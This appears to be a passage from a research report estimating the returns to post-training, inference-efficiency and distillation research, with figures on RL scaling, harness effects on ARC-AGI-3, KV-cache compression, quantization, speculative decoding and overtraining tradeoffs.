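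The training line is about half as steep, so climbing from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in compute (10,000 times as much) instead of two. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, roughly fits this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a similar range. Other comparisons of OpenAI's models suggest that 10 times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as 3 times as many tokens.

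Improving performance through inference scaling also takes a lot of compute. At the rate in OpenAI's chart, each additional 10 points requires about 2.2 times as much compute per question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes a similar pattern when models make many separate attempts at a problem, with each further percentage point requiring exponentially more compute.

Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning had been worthwhile only because it started from so little compute. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested was true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He concluded that developers had nearly run out of room to scale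 reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total training compute.

In its reply, Epoch AI says that the data are limited and that better algorithms can change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's performance improved more than twice as fast as that of GRPO, a widely used earlier method, as compute increased. Those runs were far smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. It adds that better and more varied training tasks have probably improved the slope since then.

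The reply seems right that Ord's figure of 10,000 shouldn't be treated as a constant. His comparison measures the returns to compute with the methods of the time, whereas r measures what researchers achieve by improving the methods. Poor returns to compute also make those improvements look larger when they are expressed as equivalent increases in compute. On OpenAI's training chart, a better method that adds 5 points is worth a doubling of reinforcement learning compute, but on the steeper inference chart it is worth only about a 1.5-fold increase in compute.

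Ord's argument matters more for a laboratory whose stock of chips stops growing. Reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so part of the improvement came from extra compute rather than research. A laboratory with fixed compute could repeat such increases only while reinforcement learning remained a small part of its compute budget.

### How pretraining affects the gain from post-training

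In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to avoid the cost of large language models. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. They found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text.

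For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Pretraining helps more at first because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and so gets little useful feedback. If language models behave the same way, some of the measured gain from post-training is due to the pretraining that made it possible, and the multiplier for a post-training method would change with each new base model.

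*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds, in small experiments with models that act over many steps, that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.26, compared with 0.5 under the Chinchilla rule for pretraining. Most additional compute should go to more, and more varied, training data. Ten times the compute would then call for a model 1.8 times larger instead of 3.2 times larger, and the smaller model would be cheaper to run. However, the largest budget was below 10^20 operations, and nobody has shown that the rule holds for leading models.

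Researchers also disagree about how to divide attempts among problems. Khatri and colleagues found that making more attempts at fewer problems hardly changed the curve when the total number of attempts was fixed. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends more problems in short runs and more attempts per problem in longer ones. It also finds that the results depend on how well the training problems fit the base model, so a rule that works for one model may not work for another.

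A higher score on one attempt doesn't always mean that a group of AI researchers will solve more problems. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a mathematics problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. The trained model also used fewer distinct approaches to each problem, an average of 2.66 in 16 responses, down from 3.24. But on a task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries. If a laboratory can check answers automatically and assign many copies to the same problem, success over many tries matters more than success on the first.

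### The same model with different scaffolding

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

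GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model used its maximum reasoning setting in the standard harness and a lower one in the Provider Adapter. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap in scores, because the model still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

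The model achieved this scaffolding gain without using more tokens. On puzzles that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. If research tasks showed the same saving, a laboratory could complete roughly twice as many tasks with the same chips. By contrast, the coding agent in the 2023 survey helped GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a coding test, but only by using about 80 times as much compute per problem.

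However, the Provider Adapter may not represent much new progress. A harness that discards a model's reasoning between steps is a weak baseline, because a laboratory would presumably let its own AI researchers retain their reasoning. The gain is also hard to express as a compute multiplier. That would require ARC-AGI-3 scores from a family of models with known training compute, which developers rarely disclose for their leading models.

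Some evidence suggests that this kind of gain carries over to the next model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Provider Adapter has the same two features and still helped GPT-6 Astra. However, scores on this benchmark have already reached 99.9%, so it can't show whether the features would help a better model more or less.

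Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is weaker evidence because the makers of the harness tested it themselves, and the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

A scaffolding technique can also remain in use when training builds it into the model. Users once had to ask models to reason step by step, but reasoning models learn to do so in training. Davidson and colleagues found that such techniques often work only in sufficiently large models, so a new model may make them more useful before training makes the prompt unnecessary. Adding the gain from the prompt to the gain from reasoning training would then count some of the same progress twice.

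### Why no one has established a growth rate

The only widely cited growth rate for post-training is 3-fold a year, an informal estimate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse used it to estimate growth in AI research effort. Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that Anthropic gives no reasoning for the figure. He also thinks there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

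The multipliers for individual techniques can't fill this gap. If reasoning training was a single 10-fold gain, the annual rate is 10-fold when the gain is spread over one year and 2.2-fold when it is spread over three. The right period depends on when the next comparable invention arrives. The techniques also target different tests and use different amounts of inference, so multiplying their gains would not give the progress of any real model.

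Even if the 3-fold figure is right, r depends on how fast post-training effort has grown. It would be 1.6 if effort doubled each year, 1 if it tripled and about 0.5 if it grew tenfold. Effort may well have grown fast, because reinforcement learning for reasoning started from a small base and the leading companies now spend heavily on training tasks. But no company publishes separate figures for this effort.

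A laboratory could measure the rate of progress directly by applying its post-training recipes from successive years to the same pretrained model. It would have to hold post-training compute and tokens per task constant, since otherwise the measured progress would include gains from using more compute.

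## Measurements of techniques that make inference cheaper

Developers can measure the effect of an inference technique by running a model on the same chips with and without it, which is more direct than inferring the effect from prices. In recent tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a better kernel and a better way of generating tokens each made inference at least 50% faster. New ways of storing long texts saved much more, but mainly for requests with very long texts. Most of the available figures come from developers' own tests or from theoretical models, and almost none come with data on research effort.

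### What running a model costs

A model handles each request in two stages. It first reads the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (its parameters) and the KV cache from memory. The KV cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them at each step.

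Moving this data often takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that decoding uses a chip's arithmetic capacity three to five times less fully than prefill does, for short texts at practical speeds. Batching helps by spreading the cost of reading the weights over many requests. For a model that fits on one chip and handles only short texts,

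chip time per token = max(p × N / (b × B), 2 × N / C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes used to store each one, and b the number of requests in the batch. B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of operations it can perform per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, divided among the requests. The second is the time for the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the speed.

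An Nvidia H100 chip that rents for $2 an hour can run a model with 8 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each. Under Erdil's assumptions about the speeds the chip can sustain, reading the weights takes about 6.5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.023 milliseconds.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each request | Tokens per second for the chip | Cost per million tokens |
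|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 | $3.59 |
| 10 | 155 | 1,550 | $0.36 |
| 100 | 155 | 15,500 | $0.036 |
| 283 | 155 | 43,750 | $0.013 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 43,750 | $0.013 |

Adding a request to a batch costs almost nothing until the batch reaches 283 requests. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so a larger batch slows every request and saves no money. Real costs are higher because the formula leaves out the KV cache and communication between chips.

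Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading the KV cache, because each request has its own cache. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. If an AI agent has a history of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it generates. Erdil calculates that this alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. In any batch of more than seven such agents, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights.

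### More researchers or faster ones

Throughput is the total number of tokens the chips generate per second. Latency is how long each request waits for its next token. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run at once is its throughput divided by the number of tokens each researcher generates per second. In the table, the same chip could run 283 researchers at full speed or 1,000 at 28% of that speed.

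Splitting a model across more chips reduces latency, because each chip reads only some of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results several times per layer, and each exchange adds a delay. In Erdil's model, Llama 3.1 405B reaches its maximum speed of 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, and more chips would slow it down.

Forethought's model assumes that extra speed helps research more than extra copies do, with an exponent of 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for copies. Under that assumption, a laboratory could give up as much as 37% of its throughput to double each AI researcher's speed without slowing progress. At that limit, it would have just under a third as many researchers. Cost per token alone does not capture the value of the extra speed.

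### Sparse expert layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts. The model uses only a few of them for each token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. According to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion (3%) for each token.

Sparsity saves less memory traffic than computation, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one in 32 experts at random, a batch of 10 tokens uses about 27% of the experts and a batch of 100 uses about 96%. The chips also have to store every expert. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an H100. Sparse models are therefore cheapest to run in large batches spread over many chips, which suits a laboratory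 with thousands of AI researchers.

The saving in arithmetic overstates the gain from sparsity, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be more capable than a sparse one of the same size. In a rough comparison based on Erdil's calculations, the sparse DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 at 61 tokens per second. The two models also differ in training and in how they store text, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

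*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that uses 16 billion parameters per generated token. In DeepSeek's own tests before post-training, it roughly matched V4-Pro, which uses three times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek attributes part of this result to better training data, so some of the inference gain came from pretraining research. The model also processes most of a prompt with only the first half of its layers, which nearly halves the arithmetic for prefill.

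### Compressed and sparse attention

Developers can shrink the KV cache by storing less for each token, merging several tokens into one entry, or sharing entries between layers. They can also make attention sparse, so that the model uses only the most relevant entries when it generates a token. DeepSeek-V4 combines merged entries with sparse attention. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. The savings are smaller for short texts, because attention makes up less of their computation.

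V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers and stores most of the cache at lower precision. Its main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. At that size, 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the main caches of about 900 agents with 100,000-token histories, compared with two agents at Mistral Large 2's 360 kilobytes per token.

These methods change the model's calculations, so developers have to train the model to work with them. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters and more training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether compressing the cache by itself reduces quality.

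### Lower numerical precision

Quantization reduces the amount of data the chip has to read, and some chips also do arithmetic faster at lower precision. Erdil estimates the effect for Llama 3 70B on H100s, without accounting for any loss of quality.

| Bits per parameter | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each request | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.70 | 83 | 13 |
| 8 | $0.37 | 99 | 7 |
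| 4 | $0.23 | 122 | 4 |

The first halving of precision reduces the cost by 47% and the second by 38%.

A loss of quality can cancel the saving. *Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Huawei test in which 8-bit precision increased an agent's speed from 42.5 to 61.6 tokens per second but lowered its success rate from 88% to 62%. The agent spent so much time recovering from errors that the average task took 85 seconds instead of 50. By these figures, it successfully completed fewer than half as many tasks per hour. The result needs independent confirmation, because the test appears to be Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 88% is far above the scores published for other systems at the time.

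Developers can reduce the damage from low precision by simulating it during training, so that the model adapts. DeepSeek did this for the 4-bit experts in V4 and the 4-bit cache in V4.1-Flash, and reports only a marginal loss of performance from the cache. It kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because that part was more sensitive to low precision. The 4-bit experts save memory but don't speed up the arithmetic on current chips. DeepSeek says future chips could do this arithmetic a third more efficiently, but that wouldn't help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

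### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from each pass through a large model. A small draft model proposes, for example, five tokens, and the large model checks them in parallel. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. It accepts each proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model assign to that token. This rule and a matching one for replacing rejected tokens keep the probability of every possible answer exactly the same as without the draft model.

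In Erdil's tests with Llama models, the large model accepted between 70% and 90% of proposed tokens. At 80%, a draft of five tokens produces an average of about 3.7 tokens per check. Erdil's cost model suggests that speculative decoding increases the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost. (The paper's text gives a gain of 66%, but these figures imply 38%.)

Checking draft tokens adds little time in a small batch, because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. In a full batch, rejected tokens take up capacity that other requests could have used. DeepSeek's public service used drafts of only one token because longer fixed-length drafts lowered throughput at busy times.

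*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced it. DSpark drafts up to five tokens, estimates how likely each is to be accepted, and checks fewer when the chips are busy. With real users, V4-Flash ran 60% to 85% faster for each user at the same total throughput. At a fixed speed of 80 tokens per second per user, throughput was 51% higher. V4-Pro's gains were similar. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report from another team, also finds that, on Huawei's chips, DSpark improves throughput over an earlier drafting method.

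The throughput gain from speculative decoding depends on spare arithmetic capacity. Cheng and colleagues say that limits on cache memory and user traffic kept DeepSeek's batches well below the size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A laboratory that filled its batches would gain less. Attention compression shrinks the cache, which makes larger batches easier to reach, so it could reduce the benefit of speculative decoding. The gain also varies by task. In tests with a small Qwen model, each check produced an average of 5.6 tokens in mathematics, 5.1 in coding and 3.5 in casual conversation. Automated research would involve a lot of code and mathematics, so it should benefit more than ordinary chat.

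### Kernels and scheduling

The experts in a sparse model are usually spread over many chips, which may have to wait for data from each other. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that transfers data for one group of experts while the chips do the arithmetic for another. The kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without this overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in work where latency matters most, such as running agents at high speed. It performs the same calculation, so it doesn't reduce the model's quality.

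Scheduling matters especially for agents, which often pause while a program or a web search runs. Many servers put short requests first and delete a paused agent's cache to make room, so they must reprocess its whole history when it resumes. Lin and colleagues found that such a server still had the cache for 92% of requests with under 4,000 tokens, but for only 15% of those with over 32,000. Prefill took 3.1 seconds for the long requests and 0.15 seconds for the short ones. Automated researchers would often have long histories, so keeping their caches could save a lot of compute.

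One solution is to move the caches to cheaper storage. DeepSeek cut the storage they need to about an eighth of V4-Flash's by leaving out the part of each cache that covers the most recent tokens and reconstructing it approximately when needed. It reports a negligible loss of performance.

### Which gains can continue

The table shows how each technique affects the model's output and what limits further gains.

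| Technique | Effect on output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | None in principle | Arithmetic capacity and memory for caches |
| Sparse experts | Requires a differently trained model | Loss of quality when each token uses too few parameters |
| Compressed and sparse attention | Usually requires a differently trained model | Little left to save once attention costs little |
| Lower precision | Usually some loss of quality | At least one bit per parameter |
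| Speculative decoding | Same probabilities | Accuracy of the drafts and spare arithmetic capacity |
| Better kernels | None, apart from rounding | Maximum speed of the chip |

Lowering numerical precision is the clearest example of a technique whose gains run out. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, and going from 4 bits to 1 could cut it to a quarter only once more, if the model still worked. Similarly, a kernel in V4.1-Flash that combines information between layers already moves as little data as its task allows.

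However, changes to a model's design can lower such a minimum. A better kernel for the original design would have reduced this data traffic by a quarter to a third. DeepSeek halved it by also changing the order of the calculations slightly, with negligible loss of performance.

Draft models have improved more than once. On three Qwen models, DSpark produced 27% to 31% more tokens per check than Eagle3, an earlier method, and 16% to 18% more than DFlash, which is newer than Eagle3. All three methods used the same training data. On Google's Gemma4-12B, however, DSpark's average lead over Eagle3 was only about 7%. With drafts of seven tokens, each check can produce at most eight. DSpark averaged about 4.7 on the smallest Qwen model, so better drafts of that length could raise this by at most a factor of 1.7. Longer drafts would raise the limit, but checking them would take more spare capacity.

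The longest series of gains is in DeepSeek's KV cache, which uses 437 times less memory per token in V4.1-Flash than in the company's first model. Further compression would probably save much less. Extending a text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases V4.1-Flash's arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter, so eliminating that increase would save a fifth of the arithmetic at a million tokens.

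New designs can also make other techniques harder to use. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that drafts with several alternative branches are difficult to combine with V4's cache because each cache entry mixes information from several tokens.

### What the measurements say about returns

A 437-fold reduction is almost nine doublings of efficiency. If we measured progress by cache size alone, r would be above 1 unless cumulative research effort had grown more than 437-fold, which seems unlikely. But a smaller cache reduces only part of the cost of inference. In a batch of seven Mistral Large 2 agents, reading the caches takes about half the time, so eliminating that step would only about double the speed. We therefore can't use the series to estimate r for inference as a whole.

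DSpark's 51% gain in throughput, or about 0.6 doublings, is closer to what we want to measure. If the project added 10% to the effort DeepSeek had already put into inference, the implied r is about 4.3. If it added 50%, r is about 1. The paper has 33 authors, but the author list doesn't show how long each person worked or how much compute they used. Even if we knew both, an estimate based on one successful project would overstate the returns, because it leaves out the effort spent on projects that failed.

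Price data don't suggest that such gains have accumulated quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that cost per active parameter fell slightly among the better models, and they conclude that conventional techniques still have room to reduce it. The small fall could also mean that progress on this part of the cost is difficult, although their data predate DSpark and V4.

A better estimate of r would come from running one model on one type of chip with each new version of the serving software, at a fixed speed per request. This would exclude gains from better chips and smaller models. Comparing the results with the engineering time and test compute behind each version would give the returns to serving research, at least for techniques that don't require a new model.

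## Experiments on distillation and its limits

A developer can cut the cost of running a model by improving the serving software or by switching to a smaller model that does the same work. One way to get a smaller model is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Another is overtraining, in which the small model learns from far more text than is optimal for its training budget. In recent tests, distillation improved small models' reasoning for about a tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning, but only because someone had already paid to train a good teacher.

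### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model that reads "The cat sat on the" learns only that the next word was "mat". In distillation on output probabilities, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole forecast, which might give "mat" a 50% chance, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%. Training minimises

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, with p(x) equal to 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the rest. The teacher's forecast contains more information because it also indicates which other words were plausible.

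Distillation on generated text needs only the teacher's answers, such as step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. This text is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so on average it teaches the same thing as the probabilities themselves. But the student sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to recover. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also warns that a student can pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

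In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher scores every token. The penalty for a token is log q(x) − log p(x), where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's, so it is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher rates unlikely. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but usually gives a single reward for the whole attempt. In one example, a student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

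### When distillation beats ordinary training

Several companies have reported that distillation during pretraining gave them better small models, while another team found that it made them worse. To find out when it helps, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' output probabilities. In some runs the team kept the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and data, and in others it did the reverse. In outline, the fitted equation is:

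student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

The gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and it also depends on how good the teacher is. The equation matched the measured losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of data could be as useful as a large one trained on less. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. On the newer evidence, such a simple rule holds only when all the teachers are compute-optimal.

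Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training with a modest amount of text, but ordinary training always caught up given enough text or compute, although this took longer for larger students. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's training compute, ordinary training always did better for a single student. This makes sense, since otherwise training one model and then imitating it would be a better way to learn from text than training on it directly.

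The study also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student's loss is 0.1 higher, at 2.5. A better teacher has a loss of 2.2 but is harder to imitate, so its student's loss is 0.35 higher, at 2.55. In the experiments, the mismatch between teacher and student always grew as the teacher improved, and eventually it grew faster than the teacher's loss fell. A developer can avoid the harm by choosing a weaker teacher, but then some of the progress in large models never reaches the small one. The study measured text prediction, so the point at which a stronger teacher starts to hurt the student could be different for useful tasks.

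### Who pays for the teacher

DistilBERT, an early distilled version of Google's language model BERT, is the standard example of how much distillation can save. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% figure, which implies a saving of more than 30-fold, leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The table divides that compute among the students distilled from the same teacher.

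| Students sharing one teacher | Compute per student, relative to training the teacher | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103% | None |
| 10 | 13% | 7.7-fold |
| 100 | 4% | 25-fold |
| Teacher's training left out | 3% | 33-fold |

Even the last row somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because it compares the student with a larger and slightly better model. A fairer baseline would be a small model that reaches 97% through ordinary training.

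The right row depends on the question. A company that would have trained the teacher anyway can ignore the teacher's training compute when deciding whether to make a student. But for estimating the compute needed to create a capability from nothing, the first row applies, and distillation has saved no training compute.

Spreading the cost over many uses of the student is a separate calculation. For models of this kind, the total compute is roughly

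6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. It uses the model to run 10,000 AI researchers, each generating 100 tokens per second. It then distils the model into a student with 10 billion parameters, using a trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^22 operations and running the teacher takes 2 × 10^23, which together is about a fifth of the compute used to train the teacher. If the student could do the same research equally well, each token would take a tenth as much compute, and the laboratory would save as much compute as it spent on distillation in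 about 17 days.

In this example, running the teacher takes over three times as much compute as training the student. Developers can reduce this by storing the teacher's probabilities and using them for several students, or by choosing a smaller teacher and training it for longer. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for training the teacher, running it and training a single student, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student once the compute budget was big enough.

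### Distilled reasoning models

The Qwen team at Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from a small model already trained on text generated by a teacher model. Thinking Machines Lab reports the results.

| Next stage of training | GPU-hours | AIME score | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
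| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

Distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. That figure excludes the teacher's training, including any reinforcement learning that made it a good reasoner. Reinforcement learning can produce a skill that no available model has yet, and distillation can then copy that skill to other models using much less compute.

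Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student. On-policy distillation raised its AIME score from 60% to 70% with about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. The team didn't test training on more teacher-written text instead, but estimated by extrapolating a trend that it would have taken about 9 times as much compute, or 30 times if generating the text is included. The teacher actually used was another 8-billion-parameter model, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one assumed in the compute estimate. Distillation therefore reduced the compute needed for post-training here but didn't produce a smaller model to run.

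Distillation can reduce the number of tokens a model needs, even at a fixed model size. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an initial experiment in which a Qwen model learned shorter reasoning from its teacher while its performance held steady.

On-policy distillation is now common among model developers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that they all give the same reason for using it: feedback on every token speeds up learning. However, a teacher with higher scores doesn't always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved. The teacher's scores were slightly higher than the student's, but the student lost nearly all its gains from reinforcement learning. Using an earlier,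 much weaker version of the student as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the 7-billion-parameter teacher and the student's earlier version gave the student nearly identical feedback because both had learned from the same source. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter teacher helped a similar student much more after the teacher had gone through reinforcement learning. This doesn't necessarily contradict Busbridge and colleagues' finding that only a teacher's loss matters, because they trained their students from scratch, whereas the students in these tests had already learned most of what an ordinary teacher from the same family could teach.

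On-policy distillation still has obvious room for improvement. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly on words that reflect style as on mathematical ones, so much of the training went into copying how the teacher writes. A corrected method raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 8 to 10 points over the ordinary one. The teacher's feedback also becomes less reliable later in long answers, which is a harder problem for automated research. Li and colleagues doubt that current methods will work well for agents that act over many steps.

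### Overtraining and the exchange rate

Overtraining does not require a teacher model. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model on about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 890. Both are much cheaper to run than a Chinchilla-optimal model trained with the same compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, calculated how far this can go from the Chinchilla equation:

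loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Reducing the number of parameters, N, increases the second term, and the developer has to add training tokens, D, until the third term has fallen by the same amount. The third term can't fall below zero, so below a certain model size no amount of text is enough. Above that size, each further reduction requires more additional tokens than the last. One estimate is that overtraining could cut inference compute about 5-fold with about 16 times as much training compute. Beyond that, each further 1% cut in inference compute would take over 6% more training compute.

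Pruning offered a better tradeoff between training and inference compute in their data. Repeatedly removing parameters and retraining cut the compute needed to run the largest image models by a factor of about 10, and required only 5 times as much training compute. Across the techniques they studied, they expected a tenfold cut in inference compute to require 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

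For the laboratory in the earlier example, the full 5-fold reduction would require training a 20-billion-parameter model on 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as much text as four passes through the DataComp-LM dataset would provide. Even with enough text, 10,000 AI researchers would take about three and a half years to save as much compute as the extra training used, and a million would take about 13 days. A smaller reduction would recover its extra training compute sooner.

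Recent work supports overtraining but hasn't confirmed this exchange rate. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al., 2026) compares 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. Each model had the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. With equal training compute, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter solved 58% of simple reasoning questions, while the best Chinchilla-optimal model, with 901 million parameters, solved 18%. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower. But the result assumes there is a way to identify the correct attempt, and the paper gives no exchange rate at equal performance.

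*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports close agreement with Villalobos and Atkinson, but for the reverse trade, in which a model with less training reasons for longer. It estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, but the token counts it gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. The model with less training is probably also smaller. If it follows the Chinchilla rule, each token takes about a third as much compute, so the trade requires only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. Other estimates aren't independent checks. Epoch AI bases its exchange rate of around 1 on its own earlier work, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Villalobos and Atkinson.

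### What a small model fails to learn

The Chinchilla equation does not distinguish between kinds of text, but a small model loses some abilities before others. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks, such as comparing tokens according to a hidden order. The tasks appeared from about 1,000 times per batch of text to once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare ones. A small model learned a little from each example of a rare task, but updates from more common text overwrote what it had learned before the next example appeared.

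The small models had enough parameters to represent the tasks, so Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a task more often might work better than making the model larger. A teacher model could generate the extra examples. A laboratory might then produce a small model for AI research that is good at machine learning and poor at most other things, provided the developers know in advance which rare skills it will need. This is speculative, because the experiments included no distilled or heavily overtrained models.

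On-policy distillation has a related weakness. It can make a good idea more likely only if the student already produces it sometimes, so developers usually begin with text written by the teacher. Longer reasoning doesn't always let a smaller model catch up with a larger one. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took 9 times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Research probably includes both kinds of work, so an average score could hide failures on the hardest parts.

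Distillation also can't keep extending the best models' abilities by itself. Some students in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues did better than their teachers, but ordinary training with enough data did at least as well. Ord has described a possible way around this, in which a model reasons at length to find better answers than it would normally give, and its successor learns to produce those answers directly. The new ability would come from the extra inference compute and whatever process selects good answers, while distillation would let the successor use that ability with less compute. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the conditions for such a loop exist, but found no direct evidence that laboratories are running one.

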